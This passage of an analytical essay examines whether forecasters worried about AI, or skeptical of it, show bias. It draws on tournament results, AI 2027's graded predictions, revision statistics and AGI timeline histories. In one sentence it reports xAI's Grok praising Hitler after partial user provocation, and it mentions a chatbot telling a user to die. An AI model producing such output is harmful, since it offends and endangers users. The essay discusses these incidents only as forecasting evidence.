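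In 2022, the experts therefore had a better picture than the superforecasters of where AI was going. Normalcy bias among the superforecasters could explain this, but two other explanations fit just as well. The superforecasters may have known less about AI, since most were generalists, or they may have started with a lower prior for rapid change.

The two groups are also not the same as the two sides of the AI debate. The experts did have closer ties to the people most worried about AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But when the institute compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, it found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. So we can't credit the experts' better forecasts to their concern. The experts who finished may also have been unusual, because 51% of those who began dropped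 out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The tournament is still evidence against the claim that concerned people exaggerate AI progress, because the group that gave higher estimates of risk assigned too little probability to the progress that occurred.

### Climate technology and the "no-change" rule

If the superforecasters underestimated AI because they assume that life will go on as usual, they should have underestimated change elsewhere too. On the climate technology questions, they overestimated it.

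| Measure in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Someone who habitually underestimates change is unlikely to make that mistake. The normalcy-bias charge, as restated earlier, requires skeptics to have underforecast large changes in at least four of five fields. This record covers only two fields, with an overestimate in one and an underestimate in the other.

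The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both climate and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate and less accurate on AI. People with a general prior against large changes would forecast this way, and two fields are too few to show whether that prior is too strong. A critic could reply that people overestimate welcome changes, such as cheap hydrogen, and underestimate alarming ones. That is possible, but it is a new charge, and testing it would require forecasts of alarming changes outside AI.

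The two kinds of error largely canceled out in the overall scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. For questions about quantities, this is some evidence that people should stay closer to the status quo, the opposite of what the normalcy-bias charge implies. Suppose a price rises by $10. The no-change rule is wrong by $10, while a forecaster who expects a rise of $3 is wrong by $7. A forecaster does worse than the rule only by getting the direction wrong or expecting more than twice the change that occurs. Anyone who gets the direction right but underestimates the change will beat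 the rule, so a group whose only fault was normalcy bias would not lose to it on such questions.

On yes-or-no questions about rare events, the no-change rule gives the event a 0% chance, so it gets a perfect Brier score whenever nothing happens, while a forecaster who says 3% does slightly worse. Yet 3% is the better forecast in the long run if more than 1.5% of such events occur. The institute attributes the rule's success partly to the many improbable events in the tournament that did not happen and partly to quantities that changed slowly. We can't tell from either explanation whether a low forecast of catastrophe is too low.

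A second simple rule, which continued the current trend, also beat individual forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The improvement suggests that much of the individuals' error was noise.

### Accuracy and estimates of existential risk

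The Forecasting Research Institute divided forecasters into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasters with high estimates of risk and those with low estimates answered the same short-run questions, and neither group did noticeably worse. This weakens the broad version of both charges. If anxiety made people bad forecasters in general, the first group should have done worse, and if normalcy bias did, the second group should have.

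However, the result doesn't rule out bias on either side. An accuracy score measures the size of a person's errors but not their direction, so someone who exaggerates every danger can earn the same score as someone who underrates every danger. A better test would correlate each person's signed error on the AI questions with their estimate of AI risk.

The scores are also imprecise because they rest on only 38 questions. If three quarters of the variation in people's scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that is reliably detectable in a sample of 169 people. A moderate relationship could therefore have gone unnoticed.

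Estimates of extinction risk may be unreliable too. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had considered the question before or were used to probabilities. But random variation in how people turn a vague worry into a number would push the correlation towards zero.

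Participants who scored higher on one other measure of skill, predicting what the other participants would say, did give lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That doesn't necessarily make them better judges of the risk. Guessing people's opinions about AI is different from knowing what AI will do, and it may be easier for someone whose own opinions are ordinary.

Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. General pessimism could explain this pattern, but so could a belief, perhaps correct, that modern technology makes the world fragile. Only outcomes could distinguish between these explanations, and the long-run questions don't have any yet.

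A commenter under the announcement noticed that some of the top forecasters in another contest, run by Scott Alexander, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people who give high estimates themselves, including the commenter, are more likely to notice such a pattern. The observation is mainly a reason to repeat the institute's comparison with more questions.

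### A group that was openly worried

The tournament mixed concerned and skeptical people in both of its groups. A later survey comes closer to testing concerned forecasters alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the answers of 421 people whom AI Digest, a website about AI, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Three quarters of them thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030.

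Critics of "doomers" would presumably expect this group to exaggerate what AI would do in 2025.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
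| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five tests of ability, the forecasters were nearly right twice, too high once and too low twice. On revenue, they predicted only about half the actual figure. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still below the actual result.

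The forecasters clearly overestimated only one thing, how the public would react. They expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about 50%. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, because of lost jobs or worries about safety.

Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the tests of ability, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. So the forecasters underestimated revenue and were also somewhat overconfident about it.

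Another way to look for bias is to compare people within the survey. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave more aggressive forecasts than those who expected them later. If eagerness or fear were inflating the aggressive forecasts, the people who made them should have been less accurate. Their average score on the tests of ability, where higher is better, was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others. The difference is small on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

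This evidence covers one year and a handful of related questions, and people who sign up for a forecasting survey may be more careful than people who post about AI doom. Still, it counts against the claim that concerned forecasters generally overestimate AI progress, since at least one group of them did not.

### The 2026 panel

The superforecasters of 2022 may have learned from their mistakes. Since June 2025 the institute has run a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they put some thought into their answers.

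Few of the panel's forecasts have come due, but two are informative. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

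The result looks less dramatic in detail. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. The experts clearly forecast too low, but the difference between three problems and five shouldn't carry much weight.

The second forecast concerns the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts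 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

Within three weeks, the panel had seen about four fifths of the increase it expected for the whole year. Unless progress nearly stopped or METR revised its figures downwards, these forecasts were too low as well. But experts and superforecasters made almost the same error, so it can't explain why some people worry about AI more than others. The superforecasters were also no longer the more cautious group, since they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

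The panel's record therefore supports the claim that people of many kinds have recently underestimated scores on AI tests, but not that normalcy bias was the cause. They could have done so because of faulty assumptions about the technology, without any psychological attachment to normal life. Even the 2025 survey's worried respondents, who are unlikely to be in denial about AI, underestimated Cybench results by 20 points.

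### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast from the concerned side erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario.

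Some predictions were much further off than others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

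The overall grade depends on how one combines such results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. The choice is reasonable, and it lowered their own forecast's grade.

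The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, with 75% as a working figure. Some of the improvement over the earlier grade may come from the change of questions. The new grade leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had done so badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The two grades therefore don't show that reality was catching up with the scenario.

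Their largest error was again about public attention, which did not rise at all in the survey they had chosen. They wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seems far more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but any forecaster who misses could blame the measure, and they were right to count the miss. They also judged that the scenario's prediction that China would unite its AI projects by mid-2026 had not come true.

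The slower pace is only very weak evidence of bias, because *AI 2027* was not its writers' median forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained when it came out that it was closer to an "80th percentile fast scenario", in an Astral Codex Ten post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". If only one future in five was supposed to go that fast, unbiased forecasters would expect reality to be slower 80% of the time. If biased forecasters would turn out too fast 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, which barely raises the odds of bias. A shortfall of a quarter to a third would be moderate evidence that the writers exaggerate if the scenario had been their best guess.

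Anyone who read *AI 2027* as a prediction that its events would happen on the dates given was still misled about the pace. Its writers can't claim credit for the parts that match events while treating the parts that were too fast as mere possibilities.

In 2021, Kokotajlo described what he expected from AI over the next five years. Alexander, a colleague and hardly a neutral judge, says Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, but lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo underestimated how soon AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which happened in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. American restrictions on selling chips to China also came earlier than he expected. He was too pessimistic about AI-written propaganda, predicting a rise that did not appear.

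### Capability and harm

Most of the records so far concern what AI can do, or how much money it makes. The quarrel between concerned and skeptical forecasters is about harm. The two are connected by a simple product:

probability of catastrophe = probability of very capable AI × probability of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that very capable AI arrives by some date, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then 16%, leaving out catastrophes from less capable systems. A skeptic who puts these chances at 40% and 1% gets a total of 0.4%. If good evidence then convinces the skeptic that 80% was right, the skeptic's total doubles to 0.8%, but the concerned forecaster's is still 20 times higher. All of the remaining difference comes from their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if very capable AI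 arrives, which a record on benchmarks doesn't test.

The 2025 survey included questions that fall between capability and harm, asking whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, all three increases would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the worried forecasters' estimates were too low.

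Epoch AI attributes the error on weapons mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help non-experts. The forecasters were right that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's threshold also counted meaningful help to someone with basic training. A model that reaches this threshold could make an attack easier, but that doesn't mean anyone has carried one out. Biologists and AI researchers may have no special knowledge of how often people would try.

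The record on actual harm is too thin to show a bias in either direction. Kokotajlo expected propaganda that didn't come. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project lists one possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, though users had partly provoked it. The concerned forecasters may therefore have expected too little trouble in this case. On most of the 2022 tournament's questions about bioweapons and nuclear weapons, whoever gave the lowest probability scored best, as happens in any year without a disaster.

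Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next large batch from the tournament comes due in 2030. One question, again about capability, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. On harm, both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the result can't favor either group. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by that date were mostly very low, so if none occurs, their scores will again be almost the same.

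## Forecast revisions: what biased updating would look like

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be scored against an outcome for years, but forecasters keep revising them, and anyone can examine the revisions now. Probability theory requires a sound forecaster's forecast today to equal the forecast they expect, on average, to give next month. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it is the conservation of expected evidence applied to one's own forecasts. If Ada, the invented forecaster from the earlier examples, says 10% today but expects to say 12% on average next month, she already has a reason to say 12%.

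### Steady movement in one direction

People often go further and conclude that a forecast that moves the same way month after month must come from someone who is slow to accept the evidence. In a public Facebook post, Yudkowsky wrote that if you are slightly better at revising beliefs, your own beliefs will wander at random while you watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you had jumped to six years earlier. He also asked whether Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, knows what it is doing wrong. Either side could use this argument. A skeptic whose forecast rises slowly would seem to have normalcy bias, and a concerned forecaster whose date for AI keeps moving later would seem unwilling to give up on doom.

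Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes the post and replies that the martingale property fixes only the average of the later forecasts. A small move one way can be very likely, balanced by an unlikely but large move the other way.

Suppose an accident has a 5% chance of happening each month, and Ada has to estimate the chance that one will happen within ten months. She should start at 40%. After a quiet month she should say 37%, and after an accident 100%. The average is 0.95 × 37% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 40%, as the martingale property requires. Yet she is 95% sure that her next forecast will be lower. If no accident happens, which has a 60% chance, she will lower her forecast ten times in a row. An onlooker could have predicted every step, but Ada made no mistake. If she had gone straight to zero to avoid being predictable, she would have been wrong 40%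 of the time.

When a question asks whether an AI catastrophe will happen by a certain date, a concerned forecaster and a skeptic should often both lower their forecasts a little after a quiet year. Neither admits an error by doing so.

Lewis thinks predictable drift is common even without a deadline effect. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Someone who believes that forecast should expect news to favor Macron more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad news, because two thirds of 63 plus one third of 54 is 60. Forecasts above 50% therefore tend to drift up, and those below 50% tend to drift down.

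This is only a tendency, and Lewis does add "all else equal". With the same 5% monthly risk, the chance of getting through 45 months without an accident starts at only 10%, but it rises with each month that passes without one. We can't tell whether a drift is normal or suspicious without knowing how the news arrives.

Lewis also shows why having been ahead of the crowd is little evidence of skill. Suppose the crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. If an overconfident forecaster said 99% every time, the crowd will move towards her on nine of the ten questions. But her Brier score is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, and lower is better, so she was the worse forecaster. People who expected rapid AI progress early, and people who dismissed a scare early, need a full record to show that they were skilled and not just extreme.

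According to Lewis, if a forecaster really is sluggish, it shows in their calibration. Their first forecasts may be well calibrated, but later ones on the same questions become more and more underconfident, so that events with a final forecast of 70% happen, say, 85% of the time. Detecting this takes a long record across many questions. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters usually have the opposite fault and overreact to recent news.

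### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that can be applied without knowing what the news was or how a forecaster should have interpreted it. The test compares belief movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. Someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons is learning, so she should also become more certain.

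The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Ada knows p today, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number, and p − q averages zero by the martingale property. Their product therefore averages zero too. Squaring the changes is essential because if one added up plain distances instead, a sound forecaster's many tiny steps could reach any total.

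In the series 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, each change is 0.3, so the movement is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.25, a reduction of −0.09, so movement exceeds the reduction by 0.36. This looks like a person who swings back and forth without learning anything.

A flawless forecaster could still produce it. Suppose Ada forecasts whether a bill on AI safety will become law. The bill has a 20% chance while it is in committee, where it either dies or goes to a vote. When it reaches a vote, its chance is 50%, and it either passes or returns to committee. These forecasts are right if the committee releases the bill 40% of the time and the bill passes 37.5% of the votes. The table shows up to three of Ada's revisions.

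| Ada's forecasts | How often | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 15% | 0.34 | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 15% | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 10% | 0.27 | −0.09 | +0.36 |
| Average | | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

Ada reads the news perfectly in every row, yet she produces the suspicious series one time in ten, so a single series like this doesn't prove bias.

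A forecaster's revisions on a single question can show bias only in an extreme case. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecast starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, a rational forecaster's movement will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Ada would need 23 swings of 30 points to reach that level. They suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31, which would still take 15 swings. There is no lower limit, because a sound forecaster on a question like the monthly accident can move in very small steps from beginning to end.

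### What the test can and can't detect

Excess movement over many questions suggests that forecasters overreact to news, for example by panicking at every headline, or give too little weight to what they knew before. Too little movement suggests that they underreact, for example by giving each warning only half the weight it deserves, or cling too much to their earlier view.

But a skeptic who ignores warnings altogether will pass the test. Ignoring news has the same effect on a series of forecasts as never receiving it, so the test can't distinguish a person in denial from one who hasn't heard the news. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the test to prove normalcy bias.

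A wrong prior also has almost no effect on the test. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but revised correctly from there. With 100 questions each, the test flagged 6% of them, about the same as its false alarm rate. This makes it useful in the AI debate, where a different prior is usually the strongest rival explanation. A simpler check, of whether forecasts rise or fall on average, flagged 52% of the same forecasters.

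The test also doesn't show which way a person leans. Someone who overreacts to bad news can have the same excess movement as someone who overreacts to good news. A variant does better if the accuser names a value that the forecaster always returns to. If a critic says that Ada always drifts back to 15%, the critic can average (p − 0.15)(p − q) over her forecasts. The average should be zero if she is rational and positive if she tends to return to 15%. The same check would work for a skeptic who always returns to 1%.

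Augenblick and Rabin ran the main test on 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which fits Lewis's guess about overreaction. Random noise in the reported forecasts would also add movement, but it would have had to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among the more active forecasters, a person's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half.

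Excess movement of 20% among concerned forecasters would therefore be normal. To support the charge of bias, a critic would have to show that their forecasts move more than other forecasters' do on the same questions.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which people overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to anything stronger. Similarly, prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much long before the outcome and too little shortly before it. Much of the daily news about AI is weak evidence about catastrophe, so people of every opinion may revise their forecasts too much on that question and too little on questions that are about to be settled. A test that pools both kinds of question might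 miss both errors.

### Errors that follow revisions

In 2015, the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a test that uses outcomes as well as revisions. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, describe it and apply it to individual forecasters ("REH" is the rational expectations hypothesis). It fits a line to a person's past forecasts:

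error = a + b × revision + noise

Here the error is the outcome minus the latest forecast, the reverse of the signed error used so far. Suppose Ben, the invented forecaster whose probabilities ran low, raises his forecast of an AI test score from 50 to 60, and the score turns out to be 65. His revision was 10 and his error 5. If this is typical, b is 0.5 and he underreacts, since he should have raised his forecast by 15. If the score had been 55, b would be −0.5 and he would have overreacted. The constant a measures any consistent error in one direction that doesn't depend on his revisions, which is closest to what most charges of bias allege.

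Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was positive for forecasts averaged over many people. This can happen even if no individual underreacts, because people may see the same news at different times. Suppose ten forecasters are at 20% when a report comes out that justifies 30%. If five read it this month and five next month, and each moves to 30% on reading it, the average rises to 25% and then to 30%, so one rise predicts another. A crowd's AI forecasts may move slowly for the same reason.

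Results for individual forecasters are unstable. Frydman and Stillwagon examined 24 professional forecasters of American inflation, using data from 1969 to 2014. Over the whole period, 14 had no detectable constant or slope, five had a negative slope, two had a positive slope and three had only a constant. But when Frydman and Stillwagon looked for changes in each person's constant or slope over time, they found at least one for all 24. Someone could overreact in one decade, underreact in the next and look unbiased overall. The result depends partly on the method, because a more common way of detecting such changes left eight of the 24 consistent with rational forecasting.

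Each of the 24 forecasters had supplied more than 50 revisions to forecasts of the same quantity over the same horizon. Hardly any AI forecaster has a comparable record, and AI has changed faster than inflation, so a slope from one period may be a poor guide to the next. The test can't yet be run on forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because there is no outcome from which to calculate an error.

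### How two concerned forecasters moved their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published an unusually full history of their forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the year by which each of them thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds two later updates. The dates for April 2026 come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

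| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Lifland and Kokotajlo based their revisions mostly on evidence. Lifland moved his date later in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model they had been using. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier because new AI systems were completing longer programming tasks, and they revised their estimate of how often that length doubles from every 5.5 months to every 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers, from three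 years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A critic who suspects bias would look first at this last change, because it rests on his judgment.

Later dates for AGI are reassuring to people who fear it. In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo made his date about two and a half years later, and Lifland made his about three and a half years later. This counts against the crudest form of the anxiety charge, that such people only ever find the danger closer. But the evidence is weak, because the two are colleagues who share a model and much of their information, so their revisions are closer to one observation than two. Also, nobody fixed in advance how much each piece of news should change their forecasts, so we can't tell whether they responded equally to good and bad news.

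The longer history looks more like the pattern that Yudkowsky mocked. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's date moved from 2070 to 2027. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031. Neither date moved later at any point in those periods. Underreaction could explain this, and so could a run of surprises in AI progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of AI.

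Some of the movement also comes from changes in what they were forecasting. The dates of 2070 and 2050 that Lifland and colleagues give for Kokotajlo are rough conversions from the chance he gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. His next forecast, in November 2020, was for a "point of no return" by 2030. So the 20-year drop in his forecast during 2020, from 2050 to 2030, coincided with a change in the event he was forecasting.

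In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines in his own forecast because he thought that people interested in AI safety were biased towards them, or had entered the field because they already held them. Every later revision up to April 2025 brought his date closer to theirs. He may still have been right about why people entered the field, but the discount probably made his forecast worse, unless AGI turns out to be much further off than he now thinks. He says he forgets why he changed his forecast in mid-2024, but that it was at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". A critic could cite this as evidence of group loyalty, but it is equally consistent with learning from well-informed colleagues.

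The August 2026 update changed the question again. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, and others were undecided. Leaving out possible delays can only bring a date forward, so part of the latest small shift may come from the new question rather than a change of mind. The group also grants that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views when choosing the numbers for its model. It tried not to look at the results beforehand, with one exception for Lifland.

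Readers who compare different statistics from an old and a new forecast can see a revision where there was none. Lifland and colleagues complain that several newspapers compared the most likely year in the group's old forecast with a median from its new model. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so the comparison exaggerated the delay.

### Why the movement test doesn't work on dates alone

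Unlike probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, dates have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be very likely for some rational forecaster. For dates, movement should equal the reduction in variance, which measures how widely the possible dates are spread. Testing for bias therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was each time, and using the mean date instead of the median.

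If we treat Kokotajlo's medians as averages for illustration, his revisions from January 2025 to April 2026 add up to a movement of about 6 squared years. If his initial uncertainty had a standard deviation of five years, the variance was 25 and a movement of 6 is modest. If the standard deviation was two years, the variance was 4, and he has already moved more than he should, on average, by the time the question is completely settled. We can't tell from the medians which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

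His uncertainty could even have grown for good reasons. A reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecasts more certain. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog was that it should on average, but that it could easily make them less certain if AGI began to look further off, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

It would be easier to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and track how that probability changes. The ordinary test would then apply, provided the definition of AGI stayed the same.

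### A median that recedes with the calendar

In August 2025, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone than AGI, was reportedly April 2027. By July 2026, 11 months later, it had slipped 16 months to August 2028. Someone looking for bias might say that the crowd had been swept up in hype and was reluctantly correcting itself.

Most of the shift may need no such explanation. Suppose the forecasters think the milestone has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already. Their median date then moves one month later for every month that passes without it. The median was 20 months away in August 2025, so it would still be 20 months away in July 2026, which puts it in March 2028. This accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five correspond to a fall in their estimate of the yearly chance of arrival from 34% to 28%.

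This doesn't break the martingale property. With a median 20 months ahead and a constant monthly chance of arrival, the average date is 28.9 months ahead, because a few of the possible dates are very late. A forecaster in August 2025 would have seen a 68.3% chance that nothing would arrive in the next 11 months, which would push the average date back to 39.9 months after August 2025. In the other 31.7% of cases, the milestone would arrive within the 11 months, after 5.2 months on average. The weighted average is still 28.9 months (0.683 × 39.9 + 0.317 × 5.2), because the smaller chance of a much earlier arrival balances the larger chance that the date slips.

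The assumption of a constant chance is generous to the forecasters, however, because many people expect the chance to rise as AI progress builds on earlier progress. If the forecasters had instead spread the possible dates evenly over 40 months, the median would also have started 20 months ahead, but 11 quiet months would have moved it back by only five and a half. That leaves about ten months unexplained by the passing of time, instead of five. The cause might be disappointing news or a change in who was forecasting, since Metaculus doesn't keep a fixed panel, and two readings from one question aren't enough to establish bias.

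The same allowance applies to Kokotajlo and Lifland. With a constant chance, the passage of time alone would account for nine months of the shift in their forecasts between April 2025 and January 2026. News or changes to their model would have to explain the rest, which is most of the shift.

### Which charges a fair test could reach

Records of revisions are best suited to testing charges about how people respond to news. If concerned forecasters overreact to every scare and then calm down, their forecasts should show more excess movement than those of other forecasters. If skeptics notice warnings but react too little, their forecasts should show deficient movement, or a positive b when outcomes arrive. Revisions provide very little evidence about whether someone's initial forecast was too high or too low.

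Catastrophe forecasts are nearly useless for this purpose, because they are low and move in small steps. Augenblick and Rabin advise against relying on their test until the total movement in the data, measured as the sum of squared changes, is at least 3. A concerned forecaster who swings between 10% and 20% adds 0.01 to that total each time and would need 300 swings to reach 3, while a skeptic who swings between 1% and 2% would need 30,000.

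Some forecasters don't closely track p(doom), the probability of catastrophe from AI. A commenter on the history by Lifland and colleagues asked how it had changed over the same period. Apparently one of the writers replied that it had received much less attention than dates, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical work had roughly canceled out. Even careful estimates can be unstable. In the comments on the update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers, corrected himself and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

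A fair test would therefore follow the same people on shorter-term questions with initial forecasts between about 20% and 80%, some about AI and some about other frightening events. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the test detected forecasters who gave news 85% of its proper weight 13% of the time with 10 questions, 25% with 30 and 63% with 100. If that trend continues, detecting them 80% of the time would take about 150 independent questions. Comparing two groups would take about twice as many, though fewer if both groups answer the same questions and chance events affect them in the same way.

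Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between concerned and skeptical forecasters takes about 63 people on each side if everyone's tendency is measured perfectly. It takes about 90 on each side if the scores are only as repeatable as those of Augenblick and Rabin's more active forecasters. The 2022 existential risk tournament had 169 participants, which is nearly enough, but only 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025.

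## Experiments: can biased and unbiased responses to evidence be told apart?

Records of past forecasts don't show what each forecaster had read, but in an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same evidence and see how they respond. Even then, concerned and skeptical forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same report without either side distorting it, because they may start with different priors or trust the source to different degrees.

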